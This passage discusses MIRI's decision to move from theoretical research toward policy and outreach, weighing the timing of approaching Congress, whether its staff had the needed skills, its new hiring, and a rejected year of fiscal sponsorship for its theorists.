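Staying in theory also had irreversible downsides. Political attention can fade, and an organisation that waited until 2025 to approach Congress would have missed the eager audience that Wasil found in 2023. Organisations also can't turn theorists into lobbyists at will. One reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change of course but wondered whether MIRI's staff, probably hired for their technical knowledge, had the skills for policy and public outreach. MIRI dealt with this partly by hiring new people, so it did not need its theorists to change profession.

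MIRI considered and rejected a year of fiscal sponsorship for the theorists. Sponsorship would have taken some of its staff's time and given the theorists a chance to find donors before they had to look for separate jobs.
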